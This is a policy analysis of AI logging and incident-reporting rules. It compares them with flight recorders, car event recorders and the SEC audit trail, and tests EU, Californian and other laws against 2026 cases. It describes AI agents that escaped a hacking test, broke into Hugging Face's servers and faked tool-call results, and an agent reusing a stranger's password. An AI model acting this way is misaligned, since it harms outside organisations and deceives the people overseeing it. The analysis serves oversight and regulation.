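Cheap storage doesn't guarantee a useful log, as the US government has learned. In 2021 the White House told federal agencies to keep far more data about events on their networks. The Government Accountability Office later found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline for reaching the required level, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). Agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical difficulties and limits on sharing threat information.

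The White House budget office withdrew the rule in May 2026. Its director explained in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Large AI companies have more engineers to spare than the average agency, so they would probably cope better. But a law requiring them to keep everything would repeat the mistake. Lawmakers should instead base logging requirements on the questions an investigator will ask.

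The replacement rule does this for ordinary computer systems. Agencies must be able to tell which identity performed an operation, which network addresses were involved, what data someone opened, changed or destroyed, and who gained new privileges. They must synchronise their clocks, keep logs searchable for at least six months, and be able to retrieve them for a year. The rule also grades agencies from 0 to 4. Level 3 requires only three months of searchable logs, which is inconsistent with the six-month minimum elsewhere in the rule. It also requires agencies to hash their logs regularly.

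Vought extended these duties to systems that contractors run for an agency, but not to AI companies in general. His list is a good basis for the parts of an AI log that cover identity, permissions and networks, but it omits prompts, model versions and reasoning traces. The memo mentions AI mainly as a tool that attackers use or that agencies might use to analyse their logs.

In August 2026, CISA turned the memo into more detailed guidance, the Logging Reference Architecture. Agencies had until 18 November to submit their plans for following it (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*). CISA also encourages state governments and critical infrastructure operators to measure their own logging against it.

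CISA's most useful advice for AI companies concerns the quality of log data. It warns that a log can be useless in an investigation if the data arrives late, lacks important details, has unreliable times or has been reduced to summaries, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. The missing times in OpenAI's trajectories and the summaries that customers see instead of full reasoning traces are examples of these problems. CISA also distinguishes between data that staff must be able to search immediately, data they can retrieve from cheaper storage, and evidence that nobody should be able to alter. For an AI company, the last group might consist of the hashes and the trajectories of runs under investigation.

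According to Help Net Security, CISA treats the output of AI tools that analyse logs as derived data and wants agencies to keep it linked to the original record. METR's staff, for example, could correct mistakes made by the agents that helped them read the trajectories only because they still had the originals. The rule needs some care when an agent is itself under investigation, because its messages are then original evidence of what it wrote, whether or not it was true.

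ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) is a draft international standard, numbered 24970, written specifically for AI. It covers the capabilities a logging system should have and a common way to organise the information, and companies are meant to use it with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The draft went to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had reached its final draft by June 2026.

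A related European standard, EN 18229-1, is further behind. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment in May 2026. It is meant to support the logging requirements of the EU AI Act, and it refers to the international standard for details. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, it distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users or surroundings. Companies would use risk management to decide which events to log. This makes sense for a standard that has to cover everything from medical scanners to chatbots, but a company might not log the events that would explain a behaviour it hadn't foreseen. For agents, a fixed minimum that includes the full trajectory would be safer.

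American guidance on this subject is at an earlier stage. NIST may update SP 800-92, its general guide to log management, to cover events in a model's life cycle, the origins of its data and forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk. Participants in NIST's workshop also wanted common formats for documenting incidents. A common format would be a great help in a case like the wholesaler's, where an investigator must combine records from the wholesaler, the host, the developer and the carrier to establish the order of events.

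## Compulsory recording in other industries

Regulators have long set rules for the records that airlines, carmakers and stockbrokers make before anything goes wrong. In each industry, regulators later had to extend the record because it lacked something investigators needed. Two more recent cases, one in India and one at Microsoft, concern cloud companies' logs.

### Flight recorders

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls, and keeps at least the last 25 hours. US rules require at least 88 measurements on airliners built since August 2002. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and background sounds. Investigators can use the background sounds to work out things like engine speed.

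US rules used to require flight recorders to store far fewer measurements. A Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991 and another near Pittsburgh in 1994, and neither aircraft's recorder stored rudder position. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, took more than four years to conclude that the second aircraft's rudder had probably moved the opposite way to the pilots' command. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, extended the list of required measurements in 1997.

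The voice recorder kept only two hours of sound before recording over the oldest part. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) describes an Air Canada flight that lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway at San Francisco in July 2017. The plane descended to 100 feet and passed over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the approach, so the NTSB couldn't hear what the pilots had said. The NTSB listed 14 events from 2003 to 2018 in which a recorder had overwritten the evidence, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more.

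Since February 2026, the FAA has required newly built aircraft to carry 25-hour cockpit voice recorders, with later deadlines for smaller aircraft. Congress had already required them on airliners built from May 2025, and gave operators until May 2030 to refit older airliners. European rules have required them on new large aircraft since 2021.

The FAA estimates that the longer recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than the two-hour model, or $6.6 million a year across all new US aircraft. Refitting the existing fleet would cost much more, because operators would have to buy a new recorder for each aircraft. The FAA estimated that the equipment would cost about $582 million for 23,273 aircraft. The NTSB thought that only about 13,500 aircraft would need a new recorder, which would still cost about $338 million at the FAA's price of $25,000 each.

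Federal law bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit recordings, although it releases the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. The FAA can't use a recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence. Even so, 37 of the 114 comments on the new rule raised privacy concerns. Some pilots feared that crews would censor themselves, and others feared that investigators would hear earlier flights that had nothing to do with the accident. The FAA decided that the safety benefit outweighed these concerns. It also acknowledged that it has no control over what an airline does with a recording after getting the device back, so an airline could still use one against its own pilots.

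### Crash recorders in cars

A car's event data recorder keeps the last few seconds of measurements such as speed, braking and throttle position in temporary memory. It saves them only if the car hits something hard enough or an airbag goes off. Carmakers were already fitting these recorders voluntarily when the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued *Event Data Recorders* (2006), which set common requirements, known as Part 563, for the accuracy, storage and retrieval of the data.

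The original rule required five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings a second. Research for NHTSA later found that five seconds often missed the critical manoeuvre when a car crashed at a junction or ran off the road. In December 2024, the agency therefore changed the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which raises the readings for each measurement from about 10 to about 200.

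Carmakers had until September 2027 to comply, but they petitioned for more time. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) now phases the change in between September 2028 and September 2031 for most carmakers, which the agency expects to save the industry between $36 million and $90 million. The carmakers said they would need more memory, and larger capacitors to finish saving the data if the car lost power. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only minor software work and a little memory, and that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set. The carmakers' point about capacitors is specific enough to be credible, but it is a reason to plan the length of a recording properly at the start.

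Part 563 applies only to cars that have a recorder and doesn't require carmakers to fit one. The main carmakers' association warned that the 2027 deadline might lead some companies to disable theirs. The lack of a requirement has mattered little so far, because more than 99% of new vehicles are thought to have a recorder, and the EU has made them compulsory in new cars. An AI law written the same way could be much weaker, because if it set standards only for logs that companies chose to keep, the easiest way to comply would be to keep none.

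Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs that person's consent or a court order, with a few exceptions, such as for federal safety investigations. This protects drivers from insurers and the police, but a pedestrian hit by the car has no automatic right to the data. The grocery wholesaler's carrier would likewise have no automatic right to AI logs if they belonged to the deployer.

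### The audit trail for share trading

After the Flash Crash of May 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, took months to work out what had happened. The records existed, but exchanges and brokers held them separately and in different formats. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, to build one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail.

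The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of orders for US shares and share options. As the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains, brokers and exchanges report every order they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out. Each gives the order its own identifier, and the central system links these identifiers under a single number, so an investigator can follow an order from the first broker to the final trade. Only regulatory staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may use the data.

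Records of cancelled orders have been particularly useful against spoofing, a fraud in which a trader places orders without meaning to complete them, waits for the price to move, trades at the new price and cancels the original orders. The SEC's older request system contains only completed trades, so the cancelled orders don't appear in it. In 2024 the SEC used the audit trail in a case against a Florida man it accused of making more than $380,000 by spoofing. This is a good reason to log an AI agent's failed and blocked actions as well as its successful ones.

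The advocacy group Better Markets (2026) also cites a case in which the SEC charged two men with making at least $47 million by trading ahead of a large investor. Better Markets says the SEC could not have uncovered such misconduct without the audit trail. The SEC statements it quotes show only that staff used the audit trail, so it is unclear how many of these cases they would have solved anyway, but more slowly, with the old records.

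The system has been slow to build and expensive to run. The exchanges did not declare it complete until July 2024, 14 years after the crash. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the 2025 budget was over $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, after the SEC relaxed some requirements. These figures leave out what brokers spend preparing their reports.

Most of the overrun came from growth in trading. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. Dividing the 2025 budget by that volume gives a cost of about $1.60 per million records, less than half the $3.80 implied by the original plan. The lesson for AI is to set a budget per unit of activity, since the number of agent runs could grow faster than the number of trades did.

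Better Markets defends the database's cost by comparing it with US capital markets worth more than $100 trillion, and with fraud losses of more than $750 million in 2025. Neither comparison shows that the database is worth the money. A better test would be how much fraud it exposes or deters beyond what the older records did. The group also calculated the loss figure by multiplying the median loss by the number of criminal cases, which is not a reliable way to estimate a total.

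### Who pays for the database and whose names it holds

The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the audit trail. According to FINRA (2026), major decisions need 19 of 28 votes, and two groups of exchanges can block them. FINRA has one vote, although it oversees off-exchange trading, which makes up more than 40% of US share trading. One of FINRA's subsidiaries runs the system, so FINRA has an interest in the outcome, but the court case over funding supports its complaint.

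In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement. The court objected that the exchanges could pass all their costs on to brokers while keeping control of the budget (National Law Review, 2025), and that the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. Under a two-year interim arrangement, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*.

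In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the database and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same information as they do now. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* points out that the SEC recovers its funding through fees on exchanges, so brokers and investors would probably still pay. The SEC's chairman had said in August that the change would probably not be complete until late 2027, according to FTF News.

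The other long dispute is over customers' identities. The original plan was to store names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges leave out social security numbers and full birth dates. In 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of American investors, because a thief could use them to impersonate a customer (SEC, *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information*, 2025). In January 2026 it extended the exemption to other customers and allowed the exchanges to delete the names already in the system.

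The database still gives each customer a consistent coded number, so an investigator can follow one person's trades across several brokers, then ask a broker for the name. Better Markets complains that this slows investigations down. The delay seems acceptable if it avoids keeping every investor's details in one place, and AI companies could likewise put a coded customer number in the log and keep the name in a separate file. Better Markets' objection to deleting data more than three years old is stronger, since the SEC generally has five years to bring a fraud case.

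This linking works only if the clocks agree. If two firms' clocks differ by more than the time between a cancellation and a trade, an investigator may put the two events in the wrong order. EU rules that took effect in 2018 required the fastest automated traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time, most other electronic traders within one millisecond, and people trading by telephone within one second. Agents usually act over seconds, so a tolerance of a tenth of a second would probably be enough for most of them. Even that would be an improvement, given the missing times in OpenAI's trajectories.

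### India's logging rule for cloud companies

India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued directions in April 2022 that come close to a general duty to keep logs. It said that gaps in information had hindered its analysis of incidents. Companies must turn on logging in all their computer systems, keep the logs for a rolling 180 days and hand them over when CERT-In asks. They must also synchronise their clocks and report listed kinds of incident within six hours. The list includes attacks on AI systems but does not clearly cover an agent that misbehaves by itself.

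The directions also require cloud companies and sellers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to record their customers' identities and internet addresses, and to keep this information for five years after a customer leaves. A VPN hides a user's address from the websites they visit, and many VPN firms advertise that they keep no records of their users. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India in 2022 rather than comply. Some continued to offer Indian internet addresses from servers in other countries, where Indian authorities no longer had access to the machines.

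The departure of VPN firms has been the clearest effect of the directions, and it suggests how AI companies might respond to a national rule. Large hosts have data centres and big customers that they can't easily move. A small host that sells access to open models and promises to keep no records could leave as easily as the VPN firms did. A duty that applied to any host serving customers in a country, wherever its servers were, would be harder to avoid but harder to enforce. The five-year customer register is much more intrusive than the 180-day log. The EU's highest court struck down a comparable storage duty for telecoms companies in 2014.

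### The log that Microsoft charged extra for

In May 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China began reading email on Microsoft's cloud service. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that let a user in. Microsoft didn't notice the intrusion, but the US State Department detected it on 15 June because its security staff had set up an alert based on a log of when someone opened mail in an account. At the time, Microsoft included that log only in its more expensive licences, so customers with cheaper ones could not have found the intrusion in the same way.

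The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, published its findings on the Microsoft intrusion in April 2024. The hackers had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board called the intrusion preventable, found Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and recommended that cloud companies provide basic security logs by default at no extra charge.

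Microsoft has never established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, but said it no longer had the logs that could have confirmed it. It later found no evidence for an important part of that explanation, but did not correct the public account until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. An AI company with incomplete records could likewise publish a plausible explanation and leave it uncorrected.

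Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give customers with standard licences the more detailed logs at no extra charge. It also raised the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. The announcement came within about five weeks of the State Department's discovery, so Microsoft had not been charging for the logs because of a technical obstacle. AI hosts could similarly turn logging on by default, which Amazon's Bedrock service does not do.

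### What carries over to AI

The history of the cockpit voice recorder is the best guide to how long AI logs should be kept. When an aircraft crashes, the recorder loses power and keeps the last two hours. Recordings were overwritten after less serious events, because the aircraft flew on and the recorder kept running. Most AI incidents are like those less serious events. An agent that uses the wrong password usually goes on to its next task, and nothing stops the system from deleting the record on schedule. AI logs therefore have to be kept for as long as people take to notice a problem, which was months in several of the 2026 cases.

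A chain of identifiers would also partly work for AI. The wholesaler's software could give each agent run a number and send it to the host with every request, so that the two companies' records could be matched. The carrier is harder to include, because a company whose website an agent visits has no duty to record the agent's number, whereas the SEC regulates all brokers and exchanges.

A central database is a poor model for AI logging. Trading orders fit into standard fields such as price, quantity and time, yet the SEC still needed 14 years to build its database of them, and it decided that names were too dangerous to keep there. AI agents' logs contain whole emails and documents, so a central copy would be a much greater risk. It makes more sense for companies to keep their own logs and send the regulator only the hashes.

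The records also differ greatly in content. A flight recorder stores a fixed set of physical measurements, and 3,000 feet means the same on every aircraft. A computer can check that all 88 measurements are present and plausible. In a car, a similar measurement, the force of an impact, can trigger the recorder to save its data. The open-ended text in a model's log has no such fixed meaning. If an agent writes that it has permission to use a password, a computer can confirm that the sentence is in the log, but somebody has to find out whether it is true.

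Text does have one advantage, which is that a full trajectory often contains things nobody thought to ask about beforehand, such as an old email with a password in it. By contrast, the recorders on the two Boeing 737s didn't record how the rudder moved, because nobody had chosen to measure it.

A logging law could combine the two approaches. It could require fixed fields for facts that software can measure, such as times and account names, which a regulator could check automatically, much as it would check a flight recorder. The law could also require companies to keep the text in full, without standardising its contents.

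The cockpit voice recorder is the closest precedent for that second part, because it also captures open-ended language that people must interpret. But it holds 25 hours of conversation among a few people, and investigators normally listen to it only after something has gone wrong. By contrast, METR needed AI agents to read most of the trajectories from a single incident.

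## Reporting duties for AI now in law

Legislators have so far written more about reporting AI incidents than keeping AI logs. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require the largest developers to report certain events to an authority. Most of those events are disasters, so a model can behave very strangely without anyone having to report it. The EU also has a detailed logging rule for some AI systems, but it won't apply until December 2027.

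The table compares these laws and relies mainly on METR's July 2026 summary of them.

| | EU: most capable models | EU: high-risk systems | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally above 10^25 calculations | Companies that supply AI for listed uses | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations | Much the same developers as in California |
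| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same as in California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New York's financial regulator; Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
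| Content | Nine items under the Code | Draft template | Four short items | Similar to California |
| Logs | Incident documentation, for five years under the Code | Automatic logs, for at least six months | No duty to log agents' runs | No duty to log agents' runs |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The same for breaking the log duties | $1 million per violation | Similar to California |
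| Testing and internal use | Disputed | Only tests in real-world conditions | Covered | Covered |
| Start date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU AI Act has a single definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49). According to DLA Piper (2025), it covers any failure or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

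The definition depends entirely on harm, not on whether anyone instructed or expected the behaviour or whether the company can explain it. Suppose the wholesaler's agent rebooked a van, and the carrier had to delay a delivery of medicine to make room for the wholesaler's order. If a patient became seriously ill as a result, the agent would have caused a serious incident. Using the carrier employee's password every week would not count as one if nobody suffered serious harm.

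Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but the Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it.

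The Act doesn't define "undue" delay. The Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The deadline for a cybersecurity breach is shorter than for a death, presumably because an authority may still be able to limit the damage. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

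The five-day category matters most for agents, but it has the weakest legal basis because Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the Commission has interpreted serious incidents to include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance. A signatory that failed to report a breach would clearly have broken the Code but might not have broken the Act.

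The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what a developer must include in the first report: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. A root-cause analysis and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses, can follow. The developer must update the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final version within 60 days.

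The root-cause analysis has to describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. A developer could hardly write this without a trajectory, yet neither the Act nor the Code specifies which parts of a trajectory developers must record. The Code's five-year retention period covers the documentation of an incident, so it doesn't protect evidence that is lost before documentation begins. According to act legal, the Commission recognises this danger and considers it essential that developers track relevant information before an incident occurs. But developers still have to decide which information is relevant.

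Developers also only have to report what they know. If an agent running on Amazon's Bedrock service caused a serious incident, Anthropic might know very little about it, since AWS doesn't let Anthropic read conversations there. The Code tries to reduce this problem by requiring signatories to tell deployers and users how to report incidents to them, but it doesn't give developers a right to the deployer's or host's records.

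### Logs and reports for high-risk systems

The AI Act's detailed logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives, to help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it is operating. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

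Six months should usually be long enough, but the contents of the log are less certain, since Article 12 mostly states the purposes the records must serve. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The Act has no similar list for agents, so it doesn't explicitly require prompts, tool calls or reasoning traces.

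The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 73, in the same part of the Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. BABL AI's *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting* lists shorter deadlines of ten days when an incident involves a death and two days when it disrupts critical infrastructure or involves widespread infringements.

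According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadline starts once the supplier knows of the incident and has established that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A supplier that investigates slowly could therefore claim that its deadline hasn't started, though the "reasonably likely" test makes this claim harder to sustain. The supplier may send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the supplier, which might not otherwise know about it.

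In September 2025, the Commission opened a public consultation on guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft text expressly excludes reports under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025), so developers of general-purpose models can't rely on it directly to determine how serious an incident must be to require a report, even though both duties use the same definition.

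Arranging grocery deliveries is not a listed use, so the wholesaler's agent probably isn't high-risk and these articles wouldn't require anyone to keep its logs. An agent that only ranked job applicants would need a log, even if it couldn't reach another company's systems. Basing the requirement on use makes sense if the main concern is unfair decisions about people, but it works badly for anomalous behaviour by agents, where the danger depends more on what the agent can reach.

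### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other by the developer's loss of control over the model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk. According to METR, that means death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that an AI system commits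 by itself, or an AI system's escape from control.

The fourth kind is the only one that resembles anomalous behaviour. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The statute excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, and covers other deception only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer that caught its model lying about a minor task would therefore not have to report it.

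The report can be very short. The developer gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies, describes it in plain language and says whether it involved internal use of a model. This last item shows that the duty doesn't depend on a product's release. Normally every three months, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

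SB 53 requires every developer above the training threshold to report critical safety incidents, but its $1 million penalty applies only to those also above the revenue threshold. Few companies are likely to fall into this gap, because training a model that large is so expensive, but a well-funded company with little income could.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and shorten the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York's reports will go to its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's to its attorney general and its emergency management agency. Fischer and Presta say both laws use essentially the same definition as California, so authorities will learn about the same narrow class of events more quickly.

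Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to METR, the auditor will check whether the developer published and followed its safety framework and produced the required transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in a different section of the law from the one the auditor examines, so an auditor could approve a developer without looking for incidents it failed to report.

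None of the three state laws requires developers to keep their agents' trajectories. In Illinois, a developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so the report could easily still exist after the developer has deleted the trajectories that an incident investigator would want.

California may widen its definition. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had also suggested a special session of the legislature on AI safety.

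### China and Australia

China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in China. If a company finds that its model has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model and report it to the authorities. If it finds a user doing something illegal with the service, it must keep the records and report the activity too.

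These rules mainly cover what a model writes and how people use it. They set no deadline in hours or days for reporting. They don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they exclude most internal testing. They are also poorly suited to cases where an agent logs in to a stranger's account without producing any illegal text.

Chinese cybersecurity rules cover some of the remaining cases. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Since November 2025, operators must also report serious cybersecurity incidents, normally within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. These duties fall on whoever runs the affected network. If AI agents broke into a Chinese website, its operator might have to report the attack within hours while knowing no more about the attacker than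 Hugging Face did in July. The developer holding the agents' trajectories would clearly have to report only if the incident also affected its own network seriously enough.

Australia's data breach scheme has a similar limitation. An organisation must notify the people affected and the privacy regulator when a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. In the Medicare case, an Australian public body would have held any such information, but it was OpenAI that knew about the intrusion. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering it, then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

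### The US federal position

The United States has no federal law specifically on AI incidents, so any duty to report them comes from more general rules. CNA explains that a publicly listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. OpenAI and Hugging Face were privately owned in July, so this rule did not apply to them. All 50 states require companies to notify people about breaches of certain personal information, and federal law adds duties for some companies in health care and finance. But an agent can badly damage a company's systems without exposing personal information.

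The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads people about the safety of its products. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The FTC can use such demands to get records of an incident it already suspects, but they are much less useful for discovering incidents because the FTC has to know enough to ask.

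Companies can also report control incidents voluntarily through channels at NIST and the NSA. In October, a White House task force demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately, but that demand doesn't appear to have become law. Writing on 30 November, Fischer and Presta found that no federal law clearly required companies to report that their agents had broken out of a test. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September promised internal controls and audits, but the accord is also voluntary.

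### The Hugging Face break-in under each definition

California decided that the break-in didn't meet its reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The decision is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53, because the break-in caused no known death or injury and the damage was far below $1 billion.

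The deception category is harder to rule out. OpenAI's agents faked the results of some tool calls during a test of hacking ability, so the exception for tests that provoke deception probably doesn't apply. But the agents got onto the internet mainly by exploiting software flaws, and the known fakes were minor. The category also requires showing that the episode revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A coordinated attack on this scale is fair evidence of that, but California's reading still seems more natural.

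The New York and Illinois laws would probably not have required a report either, had they been in force. Their 72-hour deadline applies only to events that trigger the duty to report. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in any of the three states.

It is less certain that EU law would require a report. The attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, so a duty to report would have to be based on harm to property or fundamental rights. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems considers how permanent any damage to property is. The agents took confidential data and credentials, but Hugging Face could replace the credentials, so "serious harm to property" is difficult to argue. Harm to fundamental rights would be easier to argue if the agents had taken personal data, since EU data protection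 law protects such a right.

Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but warn that the Act may not cover future incidents.

The duty to report is clearer under the Code of Practice for a signatory such as OpenAI, because unauthorised access to another company's production servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's responders found the Hugging Face credentials on 20 July. If the five days ran from then, OpenAI had until 25 July to report. It seems to have met this deadline. OpenAI went public on 21 July, and Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

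### Whether the EU Act covers models under test

Even if the attack was serious enough, the Act might not apply, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exempts OpenAI's internal test, and that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies only to developers of models already on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports his argument because, as METR notes, it leaves out models that a company is using for research or development before placing them on the market.

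Some practising lawyers agree. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny, he also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. He believed the Act's drafters never foresaw this problem.

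A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that it can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Euronews also noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the incident affected customers in the EU.

The virus comparison is a good reason to have such a rule, but it doesn't show that the EU already has one. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), calls the Act "product legislation", built around putting things on the market and into service. A court would need to connect an escaped test model to one of those two steps, and it is hard to see how a company can put something into service by accident.

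The Commission also told Soares that a developer's duties cover a model from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This rule works well for a model that the developer eventually sells, because the product's safety depends partly on what happened during training. It would be strange, for example, to ignore an escape a month before launch. The rule works less well for OpenAI's research model, which the company didn't intend to release.

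Two narrower arguments support applying the Act. The first concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the remaining agents. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model was already released and available in Europe. OpenAI therefore already had reporting duties for it. Under Article 55, a developer's duties attach to the model. OpenAI could reply that its test had switched off some safeguards that customers get, but turning off a filter doesn't obviously create a different model.

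The second argument is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes. However, the Act uses this phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. OpenAI thought it was running this one inside, even though the agent ended up on another company's production servers.

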